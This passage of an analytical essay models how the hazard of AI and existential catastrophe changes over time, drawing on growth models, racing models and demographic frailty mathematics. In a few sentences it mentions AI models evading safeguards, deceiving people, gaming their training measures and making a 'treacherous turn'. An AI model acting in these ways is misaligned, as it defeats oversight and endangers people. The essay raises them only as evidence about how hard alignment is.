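where c is a constant, A is the level of technology, which also sets how much society could consume, and x is the share of that amount it actually consumes. The rest, 1 − x, is what society gives up for safety, either by spending on it or by forgoing profitable but dangerous technologies. The exponent α is positive, so better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. The exponent β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it.

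Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x does not change, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption fixed and puts all the new wealth into safety, x halves and the hazard also halves, because 2 × (½)² = ½. Spending this way lowers the hazard whenever β is greater than α. Otherwise, growth adds danger faster than the new wealth can remove it, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero.

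A planner then chooses x over time to maximize the value of consumption, discounting later years. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future they stand to lose becomes more valuable. Eventually the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard starts to fall. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and it resembles the upside-down bathtub that Glaser described.

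Whether the fall is fast enough depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The cumulative hazard is then finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.
- If γ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. That is too slow, and catastrophe is eventually certain.
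- If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero, and catastrophe is again certain.

When γ = 1, catastrophe is eventually certain even though the hazard falls towards zero. Two invented hazards that both start at 0.01 a year show why. The first shrinks by 1 percent a year forever. Its cumulative hazard never exceeds 1, so the chance of surviving forever is about 37 percent. The second is 1/(100 + t), where t is in years. It also falls by about 1 percent in the first year, but by a smaller percentage each year after that. The chance of surviving t years is 100/(100 + t), which is 50 percent after a century and 9 percent after a thousand years, and approaches zero. Weibull hazards with k between 0 and 1 fall even more slowly than 1/t in the long run, so they also make catastrophe certain eventually.

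Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. They also assume 2 percent growth a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. In their simulation the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. Under their formula, the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year in the long run, so it takes over 170 years to halve.

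In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard would stay above zero forever if technology stopped at today's level. Much slower growth could also be fatal, because with the simulation's values, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for long-run survival to remain possible. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

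That conclusion requires safety to keep up with technology, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the hazard is A × x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² on a schedule that does not respond to technology. If technology, A, grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is finite and survival is possible. If A grows faster, as 1 + t to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

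### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who expect high risk now and a very long future need a good reason to think the risk will fall, and that they have mostly just asserted that it will. The risk would have to fall a long way. With a constant hazard, humanity has at least an even chance of lasting a million years only if the hazard is no higher than about 0.0000007 a year. The hazard in the safer of the two imaginary worlds, 0.005 a year, is about 7,000 times that.

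According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for such a fall. But he objected to an earlier model, in a draft by Aschenbrenner alone, because it tied the danger to consumption, while the worst dangers plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society that grows rich enough to restrain its consumption may not restrain its development of technology. Aschenbrenner himself warned in the draft that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if the risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

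Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids the criticism. In it, technology raises the hazard directly, and the hazard falls only because a richer society chooses to pay for safety. This answers the complaint about consumption but does not fully meet the demand for a justification, because the fall now depends on β being greater than α, and there is little evidence about either number for technologies that do not exist yet. They acknowledge that the fall also depends on policy being close to optimal, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments currently spend far too little on existential risk even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

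Competition is a reason to doubt that condition. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Greater wealth would then not lead to more safety, because no single planner decides how to use it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a commercial version of this problem. Three companies racing for a prize get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. If a common rule set the pace that is best for all three, they would take 69 months with a 4.1 percent risk. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the racing companies would finish in 18 months, so the size of the gap partly reflects that choice. But the technology and its dangers are the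 same in both cases, and only the way the companies make decisions differs.

Some readers of Thorstad answer him with historical evidence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. If human technology has since pushed the hazard far above that, it has already changed greatly at least once, and a later fall is not obviously less plausible than a hazard that stays high forever. Sceptics respond that a steady upward trend, a slow oscillation or a random drift would all tend to keep a high hazard high for a long time. The general argument seems to settle little without a view about particular technologies.

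### How much the assumed shape matters

Sepulveda-Jimenez tested in 2026 how far the choice of curve determines the answer. The question was the probability that human civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse, from any cause, within 1,000 years. The paper compares three structures for the hazard:

- a "time of perils", in which a dangerous period gives way to a safer one;
- a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves at random between several conditions, with different rates of moving to another condition or to collapse;
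- a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance develop.

Sepulveda-Jimenez used the same kinds of evidence for every model structure. These were an upper limit on natural extinction risk, based on how long humanity has survived, and forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters tried to change each other's minds. The median estimate of the 1,000-year risk ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.49 across structures. As constant hazards, those would be 0.00001 and 0.0007 a year, a 67-fold difference. This difference was wider than the uncertainty within any one structure and came almost entirely from the choice of structure.

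Even if everyone agreed that the risk of catastrophe over the next 74 years is 5 percent (an invented figure), the risk over 1,000 years would still depend on the shape of the hazard curve.

| Hazard after today | Risk over 74 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero after 74 years | 5% | 5% |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 5% | 17% |
| Constant | 5% | 50% |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 5% | over 99.9% |

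Forecasts about this century can't distinguish between these rows, because every row gives the same figure for this century. Even that figure would be hard to use in practice, because the forecasters gave probabilities of extinction while the models concern collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez found that the data provided almost no information about how to convert one into the other.

The range from 0.01 to 0.49 may still exaggerate the effect of the hazard curve's shape alone. The low figure is labelled "post-alignment", which suggests that it assumes people have already made advanced AI safe. If so, the two figures differ partly because they describe different situations. Either way, Sepulveda-Jimenez reasonably concludes that a single number for risk over such a long period mainly reflects the structure the modeller chose.

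### Falls with a cause and falls by assumption

At full speed, the hazard in Gan's model reaches 1.20 a month in month 18. Gan then stops counting it, which produces the largest fall in the model. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure covers the period he counts, and he suggests that a top-level AI still under human control could help align its successors. That may be right, but the equations include neither this process nor any other cause of the fall.

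His formula can show how much this assumption lowers the estimated risk. If capability stayed constant after month 18 and safety research continued at its usual rate, the step hazard would vanish, leaving a state hazard of 0.60 a month that fell by 8.3 percent each month. This would add about 7 to the cumulative hazard, so a world that had survived the takeoff would have only a 0.1 percent chance of surviving the period after it. For learn-then-replay, at the lowest productivity it can tolerate, the same calculation raises the total risk from 8 percent to about 39 percent. Gan examines danger that continues after the takeoff as a variation, but his headline figures exclude it.

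By contrast, the hazard falls during a pause only because researchers learn how to make existing and future models safer. The speed of the fall is still a judgment, but evidence could correct it. Researchers could, for example, measure how much a year of work reduces the rate at which models evade their safeguards, and whether the same methods still work on the next generation. Like counts of everyday incidents, these measurements would bear on the hazard of catastrophe only if safeguard evasion and catastrophe share causes.

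Trammell and Aschenbrenner's two models differ in the same way. In one, the hazard depends on technology alone, so any long-run fall is an assumption about technologies nobody has invented. In the other, the hazard falls because a planner responds to growing wealth. This explanation can be partly checked, since it predicts that safety spending should rise as a share of income and buy enough protection to outpace new dangers. They note that people deliberately spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, by Toby Ord's estimate, and apparently nothing three centuries ago. That fits the predicted rise in spending but isn't evidence that the spending buys enough protection.

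A time-of-perils model assumes a move to a safer period unless the modeller adds a reason for it. A causal model has to derive any fall in the hazard from something else, such as better governance, which makes the predicted fall easier to criticise.

Each of these, explained or not, is a fall in the within-world hazard, which means the world itself becomes safer. None of them happens because an observer learns which world is the actual one.

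## How can the aggregate hazard fall when no world's hazard falls?

If an observer starts out thinking the dangerous world (0.10 a year) and the safer one (0.005) are equally likely, the aggregate hazard falls with every year without a catastrophe.

Suppose there are 1,000 histories, 500 in dangerous worlds with a hazard of 0.10 a year and 500 in safer worlds with a hazard of 0.005 a year. Over the first ten years, catastrophe ends 316 of the dangerous histories and 24 of the safer ones. Of the 660 that remain, 184 are dangerous, or 27.9 percent. The average hazard among them is 0.279 × 0.10 + 0.721 × 0.005, or 0.0315 a year.

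| Years without catastrophe | Dangerous histories left | Safer histories left | Weight on dangerous world | Aggregate hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.0525 |
| 10 | 184 | 476 | 28% | 0.0315 |
| 20 | 68 | 452 | 13% | 0.0174 |
| 30 | 25 | 430 | 5.5% | 0.0102 |
| 50 | 3 | 389 | 0.9% | 0.0058 |

After thirty years, the observer's best estimate of the hazard is 0.0102 a year. The actual hazard is still 0.10 if the observer lives in one of the 25 surviving dangerous histories, about ten times the estimate, and 0.005 if the observer lives in one of the 430 surviving safer ones, about half the estimate.

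### The slope formula

The same thing happens with any number of worlds, and a short derivation gives the speed. Give world i a starting probability p_i, a hazard rate h_i(t) and a survival function S_i(t). After survival to time t, its weight is

w_i(t) = p_i S_i(t) / S(t),

where S(t) is the sum of p_j S_j(t) over all the worlds. The aggregate hazard h(t) is the sum of w_i(t) h_i(t).

This sum can change because the hazards change or because the weights do. In the formula for the weight, the top shrinks at the proportional rate h_i and the bottom at the proportional rate h. The weight therefore changes at the rate w_i × (h − h_i), so worlds more dangerous than average lose weight and the others gain it. Multiplying each of these changes by h_i and adding them up gives h² minus the average of h_i², which is the variance of the hazards with a minus sign in front. The changes in the hazards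 themselves contribute their average slope. Together,

slope of h = (average slope of the h_i) − (variance of the h_i),

where both the average and the variance use the current weights.

In the two-world example, the average slope is zero. At the start, each hazard is 0.0475 away from the average, so the variance is 0.0475², or 0.00226. The aggregate hazard should therefore fall by about 0.0023 in the first year, and it does, from 0.0525 to 0.0502. By year 30 the variance is down to 0.0005, because nearly all the weight is on one world.

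The variance is positive unless every world that still has any weight has the same hazard. So if the worlds' hazards are constant but differ, the aggregate hazard always falls, however many worlds there are and whatever their starting probabilities.

The demographers Vaupel and Zhang (2010), in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, proved the formula for any distribution of hazards and summarized it as "the change in the average equals the average change minus the variance." They note that it is related to an equation George Price published in 1970 for genetic change. Worlds with a low hazard become a larger share of the survivors because they last longer, much as a trait in Price's equation becomes more common if its carriers leave more offspring.

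Mortgage lenders call this effect burnout. When interest rates fall, the borrowers who are quickest to refinance leave a pool of loans first, so the pool's rate of early repayment declines even if the remaining borrowers' incentive to refinance stays the same. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (Lesniewski, 2026) extends the slope formula to hazards that vary randomly with a shared influence, such as the interest rate. The aggregate hazard then moves with that influence too, but the variance still lowers it. A technical breakthrough that raised the hazard from AI in every world at once would be a similar influence. The aggregate hazard would jump, then fall again from the higher level if each world's new hazard stayed constant.

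### Air conditioners and former prisoners

Engineers first noticed the effect in pooled failure records, which often showed a falling failure rate for equipment that should wear out. Frank Proschan offered an explanation in 1963, using air conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720 airliners. Lindqvist (2006) describes his analysis in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*. Mechanics repaired the units after each failure, so Proschan had a series of intervals between failures for each aircraft. He tested each series for a trend, combined the results, and found no significant trend, which is consistent with a constant failure rate on each aircraft.

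Then he pooled the intervals from all the aircraft, and the failure rate fell with time since the last repair. If the aircraft had all shared one constant rate, a pattern that strong would have occurred by chance only 0.7 percent of the time. Proschan concluded that each aircraft had a constant failure rate, but that the rate differed between aircraft. An interval that has already lasted a long time probably belongs to one of the more reliable aircraft, so it is less likely to end in the next hour.

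Lindqvist refitted the data with later methods and mostly agreed. He estimated that a typical aircraft's failure rate is about a third above or below the average. But he also found that the failure rate rises slightly as an aircraft ages (p = 0.022), by about 12 percent each time its time in operation doubles. The rates in this standard example of constant failure rates may therefore be rising very slowly.

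Proschan's idea also works as a test for hidden differences. *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a physicist's blog post, proposes applying it to crystals that form in small droplets. The droplets look identical, but some may contain an invisible speck of dirt that makes a crystal form sooner. If some do, the pooled times to crystal formation will not follow an exponential curve.

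*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects cases where people are likely to misread such a curve. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release, but this doesn't show that each former prisoner becomes less likely to reoffend. The same decline would appear if there were two groups with different constant hazards, which Vaupel and Yashin call the reformed and the incorrigible. In their illustration, 80 percent of people at the start have a hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a hazard of 0.01. The combined hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, where their graph ends. They warn that a policy can go wrong if it relies on the combined curve when its success depends on how individuals behave.

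They also produced a bathtub curve by combining two groups of equal size, one with a constant hazard of 0.14 and one with a hazard that starts near zero and climbs steadily. The combined hazard falls while the first group dies out, and anyone who stopped observing then would see only that fall. It later rises because the remaining group's hazard keeps climbing.

### When every world is becoming more dangerous

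If the hazard falls in every world, the aggregate hazard falls too, because both parts of the slope formula lower it. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026), a paper comparing two measures of spread, gives a short proof that assumes nothing about the weights. When a hazard falls, its survival curve, drawn on a logarithmic scale, flattens as it descends, and an average of such curves does too.

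When the individual hazards are rising, their average slope is positive, and the aggregate hazard falls only while the variance of the hazards exceeds that slope. In Vaupel and Zhang's example, half of a group of childless women are married and have first children at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the other half are unmarried and have them at a rate of 0.1. Both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The variance of the rates is 0.04, so the rate for the whole group is falling by 0.02 a year.

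Suppose the AI hazard starts at 0.10 in the dangerous world and 0.005 in the safer one, and grows by the same fixed percentage each year in both. The aggregate hazard at first falls if that growth is slower than about 4.4 percent a year, and rises if it is faster.

| Years without catastrophe | No growth | 3% growth a year | 10% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
| 5 | 0.0414 | 0.0471 | 0.0620 |
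| 10 | 0.0315 | 0.0385 | 0.0548 |
| 20 | 0.0174 | 0.0210 | 0.0358 |
| 30 | 0.0102 | 0.0145 | 0.0872 |
| 50 | 0.0058 | 0.0219 | 0.5870 |

When the hazard in each world grows by 3 percent a year, it rises by a factor of 2.4 over thirty years, while the aggregate hazard falls by 72 percent. The aggregate hazard then climbs, because the safer world has nearly all the weight and its hazard is still growing. This column seems to me the most worrying for anyone tempted to read a falling estimate as progress.

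With 10 percent growth, the aggregate hazard rises, falls and rises again. Vaupel and Yashin found the same pattern in two groups whose hazards both start at 0.0001 and grow exponentially, one twice as fast as the other. The aggregate hazard rises to about 0.06 at time 40, falls to 0.013 by time 48 as the group with the faster-growing hazard dies out, and then rises again.

Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, worked out exactly when two rising hazards combine into a falling one. Their condition is equivalent to the variance being at least as large as the average slope. They also mixed rising hazards with a constant one. The mixture's hazard eventually falls if the rising hazard is Weibull with any shape k above 1, or if it rises exponentially, because the units with the rising hazard die out and leave those with the constant hazard.

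The pooled hazard can start to fall while many of the ageing units are still working. In one of Gurland and Sethuraman's examples, 70 percent of the units have a rising Weibull hazard (k = 1.5), and the other 30 percent have a much lower constant hazard. The pooled hazard starts to fall when about half of the Weibull units are still working. In another example, 95 percent of the units have an exponentially rising hazard that starts at twenty times the constant hazard of the remaining 5 percent. The pooled hazard then starts to fall while about 90 percent of the fast-ageing units are still working. Gurland and Sethuraman worried that engineers who pool data to get a larger sample would fail to notice that most of their equipment is wearing out.

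They count a mixture as falling if its hazard eventually falls, however long it rises first. They also constructed a mixture that never settles into a fall, using a hazard that rises in short bursts, each steeper than the last, so that the average slope repeatedly exceeds the variance. *Increasing hazard rate of mixtures for natural exponential families* (2010) constructs two-part mixtures whose hazard rises throughout.

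Human old age is a more ordinary exception. Vaupel and Zhang fitted a model with gamma-distributed frailty to the deaths of Japanese women aged 50 to 105. In the model, each woman's hazard grows by about 15 percent a year, apart from a small constant component. Because the women differ in frailty, the hazard for the whole group grows more slowly and levels off near 0.73 a year, but they don't differ enough to make it fall.

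### What could make AI worlds differ?

The most obvious candidate is the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus about this difficulty and quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that developing safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also reports that experts disagree about how difficult alignment is and how likely catastrophe is. Ordinary testing and correction might keep the hazard low if alignment is easy, but every sufficiently capable system could add a lot to the hazard if alignment is close to impossible.

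Observers can also learn how hard alignment is without waiting to see whether they survive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that alignment is probably harder if developers struggle to stop models from deceiving people or gaming the measures used to train them. Fixes that keep working as models get larger would suggest it is easier. Such evidence can raise the probability that observers are in the dangerous world, which survival alone never does in the two-world example.

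Worlds may also differ in how much safety research reduces the hazard. Suppose an observer using Gan's model of a full-speed takeoff gives even odds to two worlds, one where safety research has the productivity Gan fitted and one where it achieves nothing. Both worlds start with the same hazard, 0.0047 a month, because no safety knowledge has built up yet. The variance in hazard between them is therefore zero at the start, and surviving the first month gives almost no evidence about which world is real.

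By month 18, the hazard is 5.6 a month in the world with useless research and 1.2 a month in the other. Survival that far would cut the weight on the first world from 50 percent to about 2 percent. But the aggregate hazard rises throughout, reaching about 1.3 a month, because the hazards within both worlds grow faster than the variance between them can offset. If AI capabilities grow that quickly, it would be unwise to count on the aggregate hazard falling.

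When there are several unobserved factors, as Lesniewski allows, the downward pull on the aggregate hazard also depends on how they are correlated. Suppose misaligned AI and deliberate misuse each contribute a hazard of either 0.05 or 0.0025 a year, with even odds. The aggregate hazard then starts at 0.0525 a year, whatever the correlation between the two.

- If both contributions are high in the same worlds, the total is 0.10 or 0.005, as in the main example, and the aggregate starts falling by 0.0023 a year.
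- If the two are independent, it falls half as fast at first.
- If one is high exactly when the other is low, every world has a total of 0.0525, and the aggregate never falls.

A positive correlation seems likelier, since careless developers would probably make both dangers worse, but this is a guess.

Some differences between worlds may not affect the hazard until late. The hazard could be the same for years in a world where AI systems would make Bostrom's treacherous turn and in one where they would not. Surviving those years would not make either world more probable relative to the other.

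### One history and a crate of pumps

Most of this mathematics comes from the study of populations of aircraft, borrowers or people. It also applies to the single history of AI, because uncertainty about one unit's hazard has the same role in the calculation as variation in hazard across many units.

A crate holds 500 good pumps and 500 bad ones that look alike. An engineer picks one at random and installs it. Its chance of failing in the first year is the average for the crate. If it is still running ten years later, the chance that it is bad equals the share of bad ones among the pumps in the crate that would have lasted ten years. The pump was good or bad from the beginning, and only the engineer's information about it has changed.

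The calculation requires a starting probability for each type of pump, which can come from counting pumps in a crate or from a judgment about one pump. For AI, the probabilities of the worlds replace the proportions in the crate, and the formula for the weights becomes Bayes' rule. *Revisiting Relations between Stochastic Ageing and Dependence for Exchangeable Lifetimes* (2019) sets up mixtures this way, with a single unknown parameter that determines the hazard. If higher values of the parameter always mean a higher hazard, longer survival moves probability towards the lower values. The 1,000 histories at the start of this section were only a way of counting, so the argument still holds if there is only one history.

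A single history gives us no way to check the proportions of worlds with different hazards. Each of Proschan's aircraft had failed many times, so he could show that they differed. Lindqvist notes that hidden differences are generally impossible to identify from units observed individually, unless each has several failures or related units share the same frailty. We cannot observe the population our world came from, so the starting probabilities remain a matter of judgment.

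Observers who disagree about how likely the dangerous world is will therefore have different aggregate hazards at the same moment. Someone who starts out 90 percent confident that they are in the dangerous world has an aggregate hazard of 0.0905 a year. After ten years without a catastrophe it is 0.079, compared with 0.0315 for someone who started at even odds. Both have calculated correctly, and the true hazard has been constant throughout, at either 0.10 or 0.005 a year.

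## How fast does the aggregate hazard fall, and does total risk stay below certainty?

Two possible worlds, with AI catastrophe hazards of 0.10 and 0.005 a year, are enough to make the aggregate hazard fall. A more realistic observer would spread probability over every hazard from nearly zero upwards, and the width of that spread determines how fast the aggregate hazard falls. Whether catastrophe is certain in the long run depends mainly on the probability that the world becomes safe quickly enough.

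### Gamma frailty

Demographers have a standard way to model this kind of spread. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) gave each person an unobserved "frailty", a number that multiplies a hazard curve shared by everyone. Someone with a frailty of 2 has twice the standard risk of death at every age. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that ordinary life tables underestimate how fast individuals age because they ignore these differences. For AI catastrophe, the frailty belongs to each world rather than each person.

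The usual choice for the spread of frailties is the gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a rate b. If the worlds have constant hazards that follow this distribution, the starting probability density of a hazard λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ).

The average hazard is a/b and the variance is a/b².

A world with hazard λ survives t years with probability e^(−λt). By Bayes' rule, an observer who has seen t years without a catastrophe multiplies the density by that factor, which gives

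λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ).

This is another gamma distribution with the same shape, but with rate b + t instead of b. The aggregate hazard is its average,

h(t) = a/(b + t).

Adding up the hazard from time 0 gives a cumulative hazard of a × ln((b + t)/b), so the chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

The hazard takes b years to halve, another 2b years to halve again, and another 4b years to halve a third time. Its slope is −a/(b + t)², which equals minus the variance, consistent with the slope formula.

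The main reason for using the gamma distribution is convenience, but there is also a theoretical one. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, note that for a wide family of starting distributions, the distribution of frailty among survivors comes to resemble a gamma distribution as more of the population dies. An observer who started with a different smooth distribution of hazards extending down to zero would therefore often end up with results close to these formulas.

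### Three observers with the same average

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three observers all put the average hazard at 0.05 a year. The first is sure of that figure. The second has a gamma distribution with a = 1 and b = 20, and the third has a much wider one with a = 0.25 and b = 5.

| | Hazard known to be 0.05 | a = 1, b = 20 | a = 0.25, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate hazard at the start | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
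| After 10 years | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| After 100 years | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0024 |
| Survival to year 10 | 61% | 67% | 76% |
| Survival to year 100 | 0.7% | 17% | 47% |
| Survival to year 1,000 | almost 0 | 2% | 27% |
| Median time to catastrophe | 14 years | 20 years | 75 years |

The observers agree about the first few months, but their estimates of the chance of surviving a century differ by a factor of 70 because they assign different probabilities to very low hazards. The chance that the hazard is below 0.001 a year is 2 percent with a = 1 and 29 percent with a = 0.25. In the second case, a few very dangerous worlds keep the average hazard at 0.05. Catastrophe comes early in those worlds, so most of the long-run chance of survival comes from the worlds with very low hazards.

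Someone who says "about 5 percent a year" has therefore left out most of what determines their own probability of catastrophe this century.

Peter Sozou derived the case a = 1 in 1998 while studying why people and animals value delayed rewards less. A promised reward may vanish before it arrives, and the recipient does not know the hazard. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) restates his result. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with average k, the chance that the reward is still there at time t is 1/(1 + kt). The exponential distribution is a gamma distribution with a = 1, and k is 1/b. With k = 0.05, the chance at year 100 is one in six, which matches the 17 percent in the table.

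Psychologists call this curve hyperbolic, and in experiments many people discount the future in a similar way, steeply at first and then more gently. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) shows that people who update correctly each time a promise survives can discount this way and still keep to their original plans. The pattern is therefore not always a sign of inconsistent preferences, though economists often treat it as one.

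A wide spread also makes safety measures look weaker over time. Vaupel and Missov prove that if two populations have the same gamma frailty and their baseline hazards differ by a fixed factor, their aggregate hazards converge. Suppose a policy halves the hazard in every world from the start, and take a = 1 and b = 20. The aggregate hazard is at first half what it would have been, but by year 100 it is only 14 percent lower. The policy still halves the hazard in each world, but it has also kept some of the more dangerous worlds going, and they raise the average among survivors. Survival to year 100 rises from 17 to 29 percent.

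### A plateau when every world gets worse

Constant hazards are hard to defend for AI, as capabilities keep growing. Suppose instead that the hazard in each world grows exponentially, as λ × e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and λ again follows a gamma distribution. The aggregate hazard becomes

h(t) = a × e^(gt) / (b + (e^(gt) − 1)/g).

Eventually the exponential terms dwarf everything else, and the ratio settles at a × g.

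The slope formula explains why. The average slope is g × h, because every world's hazard grows at the rate g. The variance is h²/a, because a gamma distribution keeps the same relative spread as the frail worlds drop out. The slope of the aggregate hazard is therefore

g × h − h²/a = h × (g − h/a).

This is positive when h is below a × g and negative when h is above it, so the aggregate hazard moves towards a × g.

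With a = 1 and b = 20, the aggregate hazard starts at 0.05. It then falls toward 0.03 if g is 0.03 a year, rises toward 0.10 if g is 0.10, and stays at 0.05 if g is 0.05. When g is 0.05, the hazard in each surviving world has grown twelvefold by year 50, but the average λ among the survivors has shrunk twelvefold, so the aggregate hazard does not change.

The plateau depends only on the growth rate and the shape a. The rate b does not appear in it, so the starting hazard makes no difference. Vaupel and Zhang's figures for Japanese women, 15 percent growth a year and a plateau near 0.73, imply an a of about 5, which is a fairly narrow spread and gives a high plateau.

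The hazard can plateau at a dangerously high level. During the full-speed takeoff in Gan's model, the hazard grows at an average exponential rate of about 0.31 a month. If every world's hazard grew that fast and a were 1, the plateau would be 0.31 a month, or a 27 percent chance of catastrophe every month.

Under gamma frailty, selection among worlds only levels off the aggregate hazard if each world's hazard grows exponentially, but it eventually drives the aggregate hazard toward zero if that growth follows a power of time. *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) shows this for a Weibull baseline, where the aggregate hazard eventually falls approximately as a × k/t, however large the Weibull shape k is. The paper cites an experiment on a mixed batch of miniature light bulbs in which the failure rate rose for a while and then fell in this way.

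### Which worlds matter in the long run

If every world has a constant hazard, the aggregate hazard tends towards the lowest hazard that has any weight. In the two-world example, that is 0.005 a year. Reliability engineers call this "convergence to the strongest population".

Finkelstein and Esaulova show that when the possible hazards extend down to zero, the long-run aggregate hazard depends only on how the starting probability is distributed near zero. For example, an observer might think every hazard between 0 and 0.10 a year equally likely. The average is again 0.05, but unlike the exponential distribution with a = 1, this uniform distribution has an upper limit. After 1,000 years, the aggregate hazard is 0.00100 for the uniform distribution and 0.00098 for the exponential.

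Estimates of risk over very long periods depend most on the part of the hazard distribution near zero, where evidence about present AI systems is least informative. Researchers can't easily tell a hazard of 0.0001 a year from one of 0.00001 by studying an AI model.

The limit may also be irrelevant in practice. Suppose the two-world observer adds a third world with a hazard of 0.0001 a year and gives it a probability of one in a million. The third world will eventually have nearly all the weight, but its weight takes about 2,700 years to match that of the safer of the original two. The chance of surviving that long is below two in a million.

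The rule fails when the hazard grows exponentially. Gamma frailty allows worlds with λ arbitrarily close to zero, yet the aggregate hazard settles at a × g rather than zero, because even a world with a tiny λ eventually becomes dangerous if its hazard keeps doubling.

### When total risk stays below certainty

As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a world can survive forever only if H, its total hazard over all future time, is finite. The overall chance of surviving forever is the average of e^(−H) across possible worlds, so total risk stays below certainty only if there is some probability that H is finite.

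Gamma frailty with constant hazards makes catastrophe eventually certain. Cumulative hazard grows without limit in every world with a hazard above zero, and a gamma distribution gives no probability to a hazard of exactly zero. The survival probability, (b/(b + t))^a, therefore tends to zero, although with a = 0.25 and b = 5 it is still 4.7 percent after a million years. Catastrophe is also eventually certain in Weibull worlds with k below 1, despite their falling hazard. Mixing many of these worlds doesn't change the result, because the survival probability tends to zero in each one.

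When a is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, but the average time until it happens is infinite. This is true even with a = 1 and b = 20, where the chance of catastrophe within 20 years is 50%. The average time in a world with a constant hazard λ is 1/λ, and worlds with hazards near zero last so long that the average over all worlds is infinite. An estimate of humanity's expected lifespan based on a distribution like this therefore depends mostly on hazards that nobody has measured.

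The situation changes if the observer also allows for a world that becomes safer over time. Its hazard starts at 0.01 a year and shrinks by 1 percent a year, as in the earlier example, so the cumulative hazard never exceeds 1. The observer gives this world a probability of 10 percent and the original dangerous and safer worlds 45 percent each.

| Survival to | Two original worlds only | With the third world added | Weight on the third world |
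|---|---|---|---|
| Year 100 | 30% | 33% | 16% |
| Year 500 | 4.1% | 7.4% | 50% |
| Year 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 92% |
| Forever | 0% | 3.7% | 100% |

The addition hardly matters over a century, but it accounts for nearly all of the survival over a thousand years. The third world starts with a higher hazard than the safer one and eventually does better only because its hazard falls.

People disagree about how probable such worlds are. The forum post *The discount rate is not zero* accepts that people might eliminate some natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, but calls it unrealistic to expect the overall rate of catastrophe to drop to zero within a few centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that it would be reasonable to assign a 5 or 10 percent probability to something securing humanity's long-term survival.

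The two positions are closer than they sound. Someone can think a fall to zero unlikely and still give it a 5 percent probability, which keeps total risk at or below 95 percent if survival in those worlds is assured. A sceptic who holds that catastrophe is certain must give zero probability to every world with a finite cumulative hazard, which is a very strong claim about the distant future. But the 5 or 10 percent is also a judgment, and it almost entirely determines the long-run risk. Thorstad's demand for a reason why risk should fall therefore still applies, though the reason only has to support a modest probability rather than a confident prediction.

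### The error of extrapolating the average

In the two-world example, total risk is calculated from the average of the two worlds' survival probabilities. The dangerous world has a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 50 years and the safer one has a 78 percent chance, so the average is 39 percent and the risk is 61 percent. The most common mistake in this area is probably to hold today's average hazard constant. Here that hazard is 0.0525 a year, which adds up to 2.625 over 50 years and gives a risk of 93 percent.

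| Horizon | Holding 0.0525 constant | Averaging over the two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 years | 41% | 34% |
| 50 years | 93% | 61% |
| 100 years | 99.5% | 70% |

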